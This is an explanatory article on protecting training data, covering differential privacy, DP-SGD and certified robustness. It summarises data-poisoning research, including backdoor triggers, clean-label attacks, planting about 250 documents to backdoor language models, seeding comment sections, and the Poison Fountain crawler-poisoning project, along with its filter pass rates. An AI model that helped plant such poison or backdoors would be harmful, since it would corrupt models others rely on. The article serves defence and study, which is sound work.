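# Differential privacy and data validation as protections for training data

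## What makes a training set untrustworthy?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from a training set, a large collection of records such as labelled photographs, documents or fixed-length stretches of text. Developers gather many of these records from places they do not control, especially the public web. Some records are wrong, somebody may have added others to damage the model, and some contain private information that the model could later reveal. Two protections against these problems are differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the finished model, whatever the record contains, and data validation, which checks where records came from and what is in them before training starts.

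### How records shape a model

A model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start of training these are close to random, and so are the model's answers. The training software takes a small batch of records and computes a loss for each one, a number that is large when the model's output is far from what the record contains. For a photograph, the loss reflects how little probability the model gave to the right label; for text, how little it gave to each word that in fact came next. The software then works out the gradient of each record's loss, which is a list with one entry per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Moving the parameters a little way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Write θ for the parameters, g₁ to g_B for the gradients of the B records in the batch, and η for the size of the step. One step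 of training is then

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

and the software repeats it many thousands of times with fresh batches.

A record affects the model only through its gradient. Ordinary training adds up the gradients without checking whether the records are true or limiting the size of any one gradient. A strange record on which the model does badly can therefore change the parameters much more than a typical one.

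### Corruption, poisoning and memorisation

Some faults in training data are accidental. An annotator chooses the wrong label, a program that extracts text from web pages garbles it, or a publisher who wanted both sides of every political question includes mostly one side of a few. These errors do harm, but nobody designed them to evade checks.

In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately adds, alters or removes training records to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker can choose records that look ordinary to whoever inspects them.

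Memorisation is a different problem, because the record involved may be accurate and honestly obtained. The model stores it closely enough that an outsider can recover it. Sometimes an outsider can learn something private without recovering the record's contents. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where establishing that a person's record was in the training set (membership inference) reveals something about their health. Removing false records does not prevent this. Better engineering would not simply eliminate memorisation either, since NIST also cites work by Feldman showing that a model may have to memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

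### Kinds of poisoning

The earliest attackers wanted to make a model useless. According to NIST, researchers in 2008 attacked spam filters with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to reject legitimate mail as well. An attacker can also use a cruder method, label flipping, which means putting wrong labels on training records, but may have to mislabel a large percentage of them. This kind of damage lowers ordinary accuracy figures, so developers can usually detect it, but only after they have paid for the training.

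A targeted attack changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs without changing its answers on others. In an incident NIST describes, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify that family.

Backdoors are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), stamped a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later attacks on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. The attacker needs access to both the training set and the input given to the model in use.

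The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that targeted attacks and backdoors leave performance on clean data intact. A good test score is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for also reporting the attack success rate. For a backdoor, this is the share of triggered inputs that activate it. Researchers can measure this rate because they planted the trigger themselves, but a developer with a suspect dataset does not know which trigger to test.

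In many settings, attackers cannot choose the labels on the data they submit. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, for instance, but anti-virus software determines whether it is labeled malicious. Attackers can still use a clean-label attack, in which they submit correctly labeled records but subtly alter the inputs so that the model represents them internally in a misleading way. Human annotators see nothing wrong with such images, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). A check that compares labels with images will also pass them, because the labels are correct. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records, according to NIST.

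NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and lists only a handful of documented cases. Besides the VirusTotal case, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. To poison a large language model, an attacker has to work less directly, by leaving material on the web where a crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk) will pick it up.

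### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that came to public notice in January 2026, openly asks website owners to feed faulty data to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its statement of purpose, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and continues: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

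A website owner can take part in the project by hiding links to the poisoned material in ordinary pages, or by configuring the web server to forward crawlers' requests to the project's feed, which generates new text or code each time. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for the Discourse forum software, adds hidden links to every page that a visitor opens without logging in. By default, it also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages not to visit, so a crawler that follows the file should never collect the poison from such a forum.

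The best evidence on what the feed contains comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, checked 322 of them by hand, and found at least one defect in 68% of those checked: a call to a nonexistent function, misuse of a real one, a false claim or broken logic. One code sample was valid Swift but wrote an empty value when there was data to save and tried to save the data when there was none. A sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

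Zhang and colleagues then ran the code through the published filtering steps of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. The filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain samples, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub, and the defect rate in the hand-checked code fell only from 66.5% to 65.2%. Three public text pipelines passed less of the prose, between 0.1% and 50.8%, but most of what they removed failed a rule about how many words contain a letter. That rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often.

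Whether any of this has harmed a model is unknown. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the output and had no access to AI companies' private filters. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training sets, stored 14 pages from the feed in the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own address. Companies that run their own crawlers do not publish what they collect. The result for code applies only if someone first uploads the faulty code to a repository, because StarCoder2 draws on code repositories and not on web pages. At least one existing tool uploads such code automatically.

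### What a defence can promise

A defence can try to find and remove the bad records, or it can keep every record and limit how much each one can affect the model. In either case, it matters whether the defence has been proved to work or has only done well in tests.

Most defences are supported only by tests. NIST describes many of them as "adopted because they appear to work in practice", and warns that attackers may find ways round them. For example, two methods that detect poisoned images from a network's internal representations of them did well in computer vision but failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. NIST also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. If every photograph of a cow in a training set has grass in it, a model will associate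 grass with cows, and no statistical test can establish whether somebody arranged that.

A proved defence comes with a certificate, a guarantee that a given prediction stays the same if an attacker changes at most a stated number of training records. Certificates are meant to cover what *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls "general poisoning strategies", including ones nobody has yet tried. One such defence is Deep Partition Aggregation, a method on NIST's list. The developer sorts the training records into, say, 100 separate groups by a fixed rule, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on each prediction. An attacker who adds or removes one record affects one group and so changes at most one vote. Suppose 70 models classify a road sign as "stop" and 30 as "speed limit". Nineteen planted records could at worst bring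 the vote to 51 against 49, which still gives "stop". Twenty could produce a tie, so the certificate no longer applies, although a real attack of that size might well fail. The certificate also does not guarantee that "stop" was the correct answer.

### Counting records or measuring a share

The number nineteen in that example is a count, but researchers also describe an attacker's strength as a share of the training data. The same count is a smaller share of a larger dataset. Ten records are 1% of a thousand but 0.001% of a million.

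Earlier work on poisoning language models during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from bulk text, mostly assumed that an attacker controls a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. As Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, this assumption makes large models look hard to poison, because the amount of poison needed grows with the training set. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. But they found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, which for the largest is 0.00016% of the tokens. Even a filter that let through only enough poison to make up 0.001%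 of that model's training tokens would admit about six times as much as the attacker needed.

An attacker has to plant many more documents than reach the finished training set, because text extraction and filtering remove most of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text left in a website's comment section reaches a training set by simulating the attack on archived pages, without posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through filtering, for an overall chance of 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, though only some 6,500 of those would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider that within reach of automated posting. Even 0.13%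 is larger than it sounds, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

However, the success of the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur, Bhongade and colleagues, 2026) depended on the percentage of poisoned records, not their number. A reader's comment on the companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), suggests a plausible reason. Clean data never contains a rare trigger phrase, so no amount of it contradicts the backdoor. But when an attack tries to shift a model's behaviour broadly, every clean record on the same subject works against it. The post itself says that nobody can yet predict the smallest amount of poison that a given goal requires. Poison Fountain's errors have no trigger, and a great deal of correct code contradicts them. If the reader's explanation is right, those errors would need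 to make up a substantial share of the data to have much effect, far more than fourteen archived pages.

### Limiting influence and checking records

A randomised training procedure is differentially private if changing one record can change the probability of any outcome only by a small factor fixed in advance, plus a small allowance. For neural networks, developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. The same limit applies to an accurate medical note, a mislabelled photograph and a planted backdoor, because no part of the procedure depends on whether a record is true. The technique can limit both poisoning and memorisation, because a record that barely changes the model can't introduce much harmful behaviour or leave much information to recover. The guarantee weakens as the number of changed records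 grows, and the noise can reduce accuracy. False records also stay in the training set, where they are allowed as much influence as true ones.

Data validation works on the records themselves. A developer can trace a dataset's provenance (its documented origin and every later change), confirm that files have not changed since someone approved them, remove duplicates, and filter out garbled, suspicious or private material. Validation keeps the records it catches out of training entirely, which differential privacy cannot do. But it does not limit the influence of a record that passes. The Swift sample that saves nothing when there is something to save is well-formed code, and if a filter admits it, ordinary training will add its gradient to the sum at full size.

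## How does differential privacy limit the effect of one record?

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. Its definition applies to any randomised procedure. For a machine-learning model, the procedure is the entire training run and the result is the finished model. Training uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different models.

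### The definition

Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the procedure, and S is any set of results that M could produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every such set,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This definition comes from *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006), which called the property "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability". It limits how much one record can change the probability of anything the finished model might do, such as completing a sentence with a certain phone number. If training without the record has probability p of producing a model that does this, training with the record has probability at most e^ε × p + δ. The same bound holds when D and D′ are swapped, so the record cannot make the behaviour much less likely either.

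The factor e^ε is about 1.105 for ε = 0.1, 2.718 for ε = 1 and 7.389 for ε = 2. When δ = 0, an outcome with a 1% chance without the record has at most a 1.1%, 2.7% or 7.4% chance with it, respectively. For more likely outcomes, multiplying by e^ε can give more than 100%, but the inequality also applies to the chance that the outcome doesn't happen, which gives a tighter limit. A 50% chance can rise to at most 55% at ε = 0.1, 82% at ε = 1 and 93% at ε = 2.

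*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners consider values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. Ten is a loose limit because e^10 is about 22,000, so the inequality alone would let one record turn a one-in-22,000 event into a near certainty. A developer who chooses such a value is relying mostly on evidence that real attacks fall well short of the worst case.

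The original definition had no δ. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset. It has to be very small because a procedure can satisfy the definition and still clearly not be private. For example, a procedure that half the time publishes one randomly chosen row of an n-row dataset in full satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n). Developers therefore usually set δ below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as an example, which is about one in four million for a million records.

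Differential privacy limits only what a model learns because of any one record. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the paper that first defined the property, gives the example of Alice, who smokes. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at risk. They would conclude the same if she had stayed out of the study, so the definition permits this inference. Likewise, a model can still learn any pattern that many records support, even if the pattern is false.

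*Our Data, Ourselves* also points out that, under differential privacy, a participant has little incentive to misreport a value, because doing so could not substantially change the probability of any outcome.

### Neighbouring datasets and the privacy unit

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, but researchers define this difference in several ways. Some add or remove a record. Others replace one record with another, which keeps the dataset the same size, or with a blank.

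It matters for poisoning whether privacy is defined by adding or removing a record or by replacing one, because uploading a new file adds a record, while editing an existing web page replaces one. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private when a record is added or removed is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private when a record is replaced (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Membership*). At ε = 1, the multiplicative factor in the guarantee rises from e ≈ 2.7 to e² ≈ 7.4.

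Most software libraries report the ε for adding or removing a record, which is smaller than the ε for replacing one. Pradhan and colleagues tested whether this misleads people who want to protect a record's contents. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, 2,500 times. Half the runs included a chosen picture, and the other half included a substitute that pulled the parameters as close to the opposite direction as possible. They then measured how reliably an observer could tell which of the two pictures a model was trained on. When each batch contained a large share of the records, the observer exceeded the limit implied by the add-or-remove ε, though the results stayed consistent with the replacement ε. Networks trained from scratch were harder to tell apart, and swapping an input was not enough to exceed the add-or-remove limit.

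A developer must also decide what counts as one record, known as the privacy unit. It could be a single document, everything one user contributed, or all the patients of one hospital. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of people talking to a banking assistant. If the unit is one conversation, the guarantee covers each conversation separately, but a customer's account number may appear in twenty of them. If the unit is the customer, the guarantee covers all twenty together. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit.

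Larger units give stronger protection, but a dataset contains fewer of them. Fine-tuning a large language model privately typically requires at least tens of thousands of units, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. A company may have that many customers, but hardly anyone has data from that many hospitals. The unit also determines how many records an attacker's poisoned data counts as. If the unit is the user, a hundred planted documents from one account count as one record, but differential privacy doesn't stop the attacker from opening more accounts.

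### DP-SGD step by step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, limit each record's effect at every step of training. Their method, DP-SGD, is a private version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training on one random batch after another. Training a model in the ordinary way and adding noise to the finished parameters does not work, they explain, because in general nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move a neural network's final parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

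The developer chooses the number of steps, a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It goes through all N records and puts each one in the batch with probability q, independently of the others. The batch contains L = qN records on average, but its size varies.
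2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the norm is greater than C, the software shrinks the gradient to length C and keeps its direction. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the norm.
4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each entry of the sum. The numbers come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
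5. It divides the noisy sum by L, multiplies it by the step size η, and subtracts the result from the parameters.
6. It adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

Many developers clip gradients to keep training stable, even when they aren't concerned with privacy. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping the batch's average gradient is usually enough for that purpose. Privacy requires clipping each record's gradient before averaging, because otherwise one very large gradient would determine the direction of the average.

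### An example with one planted record

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch contains three records, one of them planted. The gradients of the other two records have norms 0.5 and 1 and are nonzero only for the first parameter. The planted record's gradient has norm 40 and is nonzero only for the second. The clipping norm C is 1.

| Record | Gradient | Norm | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
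| Honest record A | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Honest record B | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Planted record | (0, 40) | 40 | (0, 1) |
| Sum | (1.5, 40) | | (1.5, 1) |

With a step size of 0.1 and division by three, ordinary training changes the parameters by (−0.05, −1.33). The planted record moves its parameter about 27 times as far as the two honest records together move theirs. With clipping, and before any noise, the change is (−0.05, −0.033). The honest records have the same effect as before, and the planted record's effect falls to a fortieth of its earlier size. It is still twice the effect of record A, because clipping treats the planted record's gradient like any other long gradient.

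Clipping alone does not make the procedure private. The second entry of the sum is 1 with the planted record and 0 without it, so anyone who knew the honest records could tell from the sum whether the planted record was included. The result (1.5, 1) is possible only with that record, so no finite factor e^ε can bound the ratio of its probabilities in the two cases.

Suppose the software now adds noise with σ = 1, so that the standard deviation is also 1, and draws 0.4 for the second entry, which becomes 1.4. Without the planted record, the software could have produced the same value by drawing 1.4, which would not be unusual. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at this point shows that a value of 1.4 is e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as likely with the record as without it. More generally, a value of y is e^(y − 0.5) times as likely. At y = 5 the ratio is 90, but even with the planted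 record, the software produces a value that large only about three times in 100,000. The ratio has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise can satisfy the definition only with a δ above zero, which allows for these rare draws.

Noise without clipping would fail too. The second entry would be 40 with the planted record and 0 without it, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 can't hide that gap. A value near 40 would be about e^800 times as likely with the record. The developer could add 40 times as much noise, but the next attacker might submit a record with a gradient of norm 400. The proof requires an upper limit on how much one record can change the sum. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* calls this limit the sensitivity. Clipping sets it at C for adding or removing any possible record, so the software can scale the noise to match. Replacing a record can change the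 sum by as much as 2C, if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, which is why the guarantee for replacement is weaker.

The noise is proportional to C, so clipping harder does not increase privacy. Halving C halves both the largest contribution of a record and the noise. The privacy loss depends on σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, so it matters less in a large batch. Sinha and colleagues used batches averaging about 518,000 sequences.

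### Adding up the privacy loss

The privacy analysis of a whole training run depends on two facts. The first, called post-processing, is that any computation on the output of a differentially private procedure has the same ε and δ, if it doesn't use the private data again. The software can therefore update the model with the noisy sum, and the developer can publish the model, without further loss of privacy. The second, called composition, is that when several differentially private procedures use the same data, their combined result is also differentially private, with ε and δ no greater than the sums of the separate values.

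For long training runs, adding up the ε of each step gives a total too large to be useful. Ten thousand steps with ε = 0.01 each, for example, add up to ε = 100. The advanced composition theorem gives a total of about 5.8 for the same steps, but raises δ by 0.00001. Vadhan explains that the total can be so much lower because the noisy result of one step may be evidence that a record was present, while the next may be evidence that it was absent, and the two partly cancel.

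Random sampling also helps. If q is 0.01, a given record is missing from 99 batches in 100 on average, and the privacy loss at each step falls roughly in proportion to q. Abadi and colleagues developed an accounting method, the moments accountant, that uses both the sampling and the exact shape of the Gaussian noise. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, which goes through the data about a hundred times, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34. The corresponding values of e^ε are about 3.5 and more than 11,000. Both bounds apply to the same training run and the same model, so the improvement comes entirely from the better proof.

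*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that a single procedure satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, with a smaller δ for a larger ε. An accounting method that keeps only one pair from each step loses information. Newer methods avoid this loss by tracking the whole curve.

Developers often choose the privacy guarantee first, then calculate the noise it requires. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on 14,732 dialogues with ε = 4, δ = 0.00002 and a clipping norm of only 0.001. The software calculates the noise from the planned number of updates, about 43 here. Training beyond that number causes an error, because further updates would exceed the declared ε. Stopping early keeps the guarantee, but the updates already made will have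 had more noise than they needed. The declared ε is valid only if the software samples, clips and counts exactly as the proof assumes.

The guarantee that Abadi and colleagues give for each record holds even if an attacker knows the training method, sees all the model's parameters, and controls some or all of the other training records.

### Several records at once

Most attackers would plant more than one record. Ordinary data can also contain several records from or about the same person. Ponomareva and colleagues mention people with two accounts, and families in which several members write about one person's illness. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for groups of records, known as group privacy.

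Suppose that D₀ and D_k differ in k records. Change the records one at a time, which produces a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k, each a neighbour of the next. Write p₀, p₁, p₂, …, p_k for the probability of some event under each of them. The definition gives

p₀ ≤ e^ε × p₁ + δ

and it also gives p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₂ + δ. Putting the second inequality into the first produces

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

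which is the guarantee for a replaced record that Pradhan and colleagues use. Continuing to the end of the chain gives

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) × p_k + (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

The terms in the last bracket form a geometric series, each e^ε times the one before, and they add up to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). So for k records, ε becomes kε, and δ is multiplied by this sum. Vadhan's original statement of the result has a larger multiplier, k × e^(kε). Vadhan (2017) notes in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the same proof can improve it. For ten records at ε = 1, the original multiplier is about 220,000 and the exact sum is about 12,800.

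The factor e^(kε) grows quickly:

| Records changed (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 50 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A probability cannot be more than 1, so the inequality soon stops limiting an event's probability as more records change. For an event with a 1% chance, five changed records are enough at ε = 1, because the factor is then 148, and 148 times 1% is more than 100%. At ε = 0.1, it takes 47. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents, which would give a factor of about 72 billion even at ε = 0.1. δ also grows with the number of changed records. Starting from δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, ten changed records raise δ to 0.13, and thirteen raise it above 1, where the guarantee no longer limits the probability of any event.

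These figures are pessimistic for DP-SGD because the derivation uses only ε and δ, so it has to cover every possible private procedure. An accounting method that starts from the actual clipping and noise can give stronger guarantees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* strengthens them further by treating additions and removals separately. But no accounting method can compensate for too little noise. If ten planted records in the two-parameter example all pushed in the same direction, they would move the second entry of the sum by 10, while the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1.

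## What does differential privacy prove about tampering?

Differential privacy limits how much changing a few training records can alter the probability of any outcome, including the one an attacker wants, so a proof of privacy also gives a limit on the effect of poisoning. Researchers have used such proofs to bound how close an attacker can come to a goal on average, and to certify that particular predictions would stay the same if somebody had changed a few records.

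### A limit on the attacker's success

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) express an attacker's goal as a cost, a number that is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. If the goal is to get one advertisement past a spam filter, the cost could be the filter's loss on that advertisement with the label "legitimate". Private training is random, so the cost differs from run to run, and the theorem concerns its average, J. The attacker knows all the records, the training method and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers the software will draw. They may add, remove or edit up to k records.

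If the cost is never negative and training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

The proof starts from the definition of differential privacy, which implies that, for any threshold a, the cost is at most e^ε times as likely to exceed a with the clean data as with one record changed. Because the cost is non-negative, its average J equals the area under the curve that shows the probability of exceeding each a. The curve for the clean data is never higher than e^ε times the curve for the changed data, so the same is true of the areas, and J(clean) ≤ e^ε × J(one record changed). Repeating this step for k records, one at a time, as in the derivation of group privacy, gives the theorem.

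Suppose the spam filter has an average cost of 2 on clean data and ε is 0.1. An attacker who changes ten records cannot bring the average below 2 × e^(−1), or about 0.74. With fifty records the limit is about 0.013, which hardly restricts the attacker.

Turned round, the theorem gives the smallest number of records with which an attacker could divide the cost by some factor τ:

k ≥ (1/ε) × ln τ

| Reduction in cost (τ) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
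|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 times | 47 | 5 | 3 |

An attacker needs at least seven records to halve the cost at ε = 0.1, and at least two to cut it tenfold at ε = 2. Even with seven records, an attacker may fall far short of halving the cost.

Some attackers want a model to perform badly rather than give a particular answer. Ma and colleagues represent this goal by setting the attacker's cost to the negative of the model's loss. Then changing k records can multiply the average loss by at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, changing ten records can raise the average loss to at most 2.7 times its value without tampering.

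DP-SGD always has a δ above zero, which weakens the theorem. The cost now needs an upper limit, because a procedure may behave arbitrarily badly with probability δ, and an unlimited cost in those rare runs could dominate the average. Write B for the largest possible cost and c for Bδ/(e^ε − 1). For a non-negative cost the theorem becomes

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × (J(clean) + c) − c

With δ = 0, no attacker can reduce the average cost to zero. With δ above zero, the theorem's lower bound on the average cost falls below zero once the attacker tampers with enough records, and the theorem no longer rules out complete success. For a cost between 0 and 1 with a clean average of 0.5, and δ = 0.00001, this happens at 12 records if ε = 1 and at 86 if ε = 0.1. Little protection is lost, because even with δ = 0, the bound after 12 records at ε = 1 would be about 0.000003.

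### Attacks on private regression

To test how close a real attack comes to this limit, Ma and colleagues attacked two simple kinds of model: logistic regression, which chooses between two labels, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They made each private in two ways. One adds a random term to the loss before training, and the other adds noise to the parameters after normal training. Unlike neural networks, these models have a known limit on how far one record can move their parameters, which makes adding noise at the end workable.

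The attacker edits k existing records. In the more effective version of the attack, they choose these by working out how they would alter every record if large changes were penalized, then selecting the k that would change most. They then adjust those records by gradient descent, the same method that trains a model, but here the gradient measures how the attack's average loss would change if the record changed. After each step they scale the edited records back into the permitted range, so that none has an obviously impossible value.

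On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, editing ten records did not significantly reduce the cost. When the attacker wanted particular labels on a test set, the average cost was 0.49 with ten edited records and 0.32 when the attacker could edit all 317. When the attacker wanted particular parameters, the costs were 3.43 and 1.20, respectively.

The researchers also tested the attack on two real datasets. One describes the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. At ε = 0.1, with either method of adding noise, editing up to 100 records brought the average loss on the wrong labels below 0.69, the value for a model that rates both labels equally likely. The other dataset has 1,598 red wines with quality scores, and the attacker wanted the model to predict a high score for the worst wine. At ε =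 1, editing 100 records, about 6.3% of the data, effectively reduced the loss on that high score.

All of this is consistent with the theorem. With 100 edited records and ε = 1, the factor e^(−kε) is about 4 × 10^(−44), so the theorem guarantees almost no protection. But in every experiment, the attacks were less successful than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee, so an analysis of a specific training method might give a tighter limit, or their attack might be too weak. With 100 edited records, the gap between the attack's results and the theorem's limit narrowed as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

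*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to k malicious users in federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. In tests of several kinds of poisoning, the measured effects of the attacks generally came close to the limit when there were few poisoned users or records, or when the attack was strong. The limit can therefore be a fair description of what an attacker could do when k is small, but it is mostly uninformative when k is large.

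### Certificates for single predictions

A limit on an average still allows individual failures, whereas a certificate covers a single prediction. For example, a model that reads road signs can do well over a whole test set and still misread one sign that an attacker chose.

Suppose a developer could repeat private training many times on the same data and show each model the same picture. Let p₁ be the probability that a model gives the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. The developer's final answer is the most common label. If an attacker changes k records, pure ε-privacy implies that the first probability is still at least e^(−kε) × p₁ and the second is at most e^(kε) × p₂. The answer therefore cannot change if

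p₁ > e^(2kε) × p₂

If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, their ratio is 9, so kε must be less than half of ln 9, or about 1.1. The prediction is safe against ten changed records at ε = 0.1, two at ε = 0.5, one at ε = 1 and none at ε = 2.

This rule is slightly stricter than necessary. It assumes that the leading label loses as much probability as possible while the runner-up gains as much as possible, but both cannot always happen together. In this example, all labels other than the leader have a combined probability of 0.1, and k changed records can raise that to at most e^(kε) × 0.1. If the result is below one half, the leading label still has the highest probability. That requires e^(kε) to be less than 5, which allows up to 16 changed records at ε = 0.1 but still only one at ε = 1.

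For δ above zero, Xie and colleagues derive a formula for the number of changes that a prediction can survive. It is any k below

(1/2ε) × ln [ (p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the number of certified changes is still ten. δ matters more when the models are nearly unanimous. A label that wins every time has p₂ = 0, so with δ = 0 it would be safe against any number of changes. With δ = 0.00001, the formula certifies it against 46 changes at ε = 0.1 and six at ε = 1.

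More noise can make a certificate worse. It lowers ε, which helps, but it also makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree. Suppose that halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces p₁ from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises p₂ to 0.4. By the simple rule, the prediction is then safe against four changed records instead of ten. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, moderately strong privacy improved certified predictions, but very strong privacy could make them worse.

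### The 2023 certificates and their correction

The exact values of p₁ and p₂ are unknown, so a developer has to estimate them by training many models. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 models with DP-SGD on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they trained 500 models on subsets of 10,000 pictures. They counted the models' votes on each test picture, calculated a cautious lower estimate for p₁ and a cautious upper estimate for p₂, and searched for the largest number of records that could be changed without changing the picture's predicted label. If the two estimates overlapped, they issued no certificate.

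The estimates are meant to be right with 99.9% confidence, which weakens the guarantee. Even if all 1,000 models agree on a label, a developer can conclude at that confidence only that its true probability is at least 99.3%. If the runner-up gets the remaining 0.7%, the simple rule certifies the prediction against 24 changed records at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 1.

Liu and colleagues measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the models label correctly with a certificate for at least a given number of changed records. On Fashion-MNIST, they reported 52.21% for 80 changed records, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. They also tried averaging the models' confidence in each label instead of counting votes, which gave larger certificates for pictures with very high confidence and smaller ones for pictures with moderate confidence.

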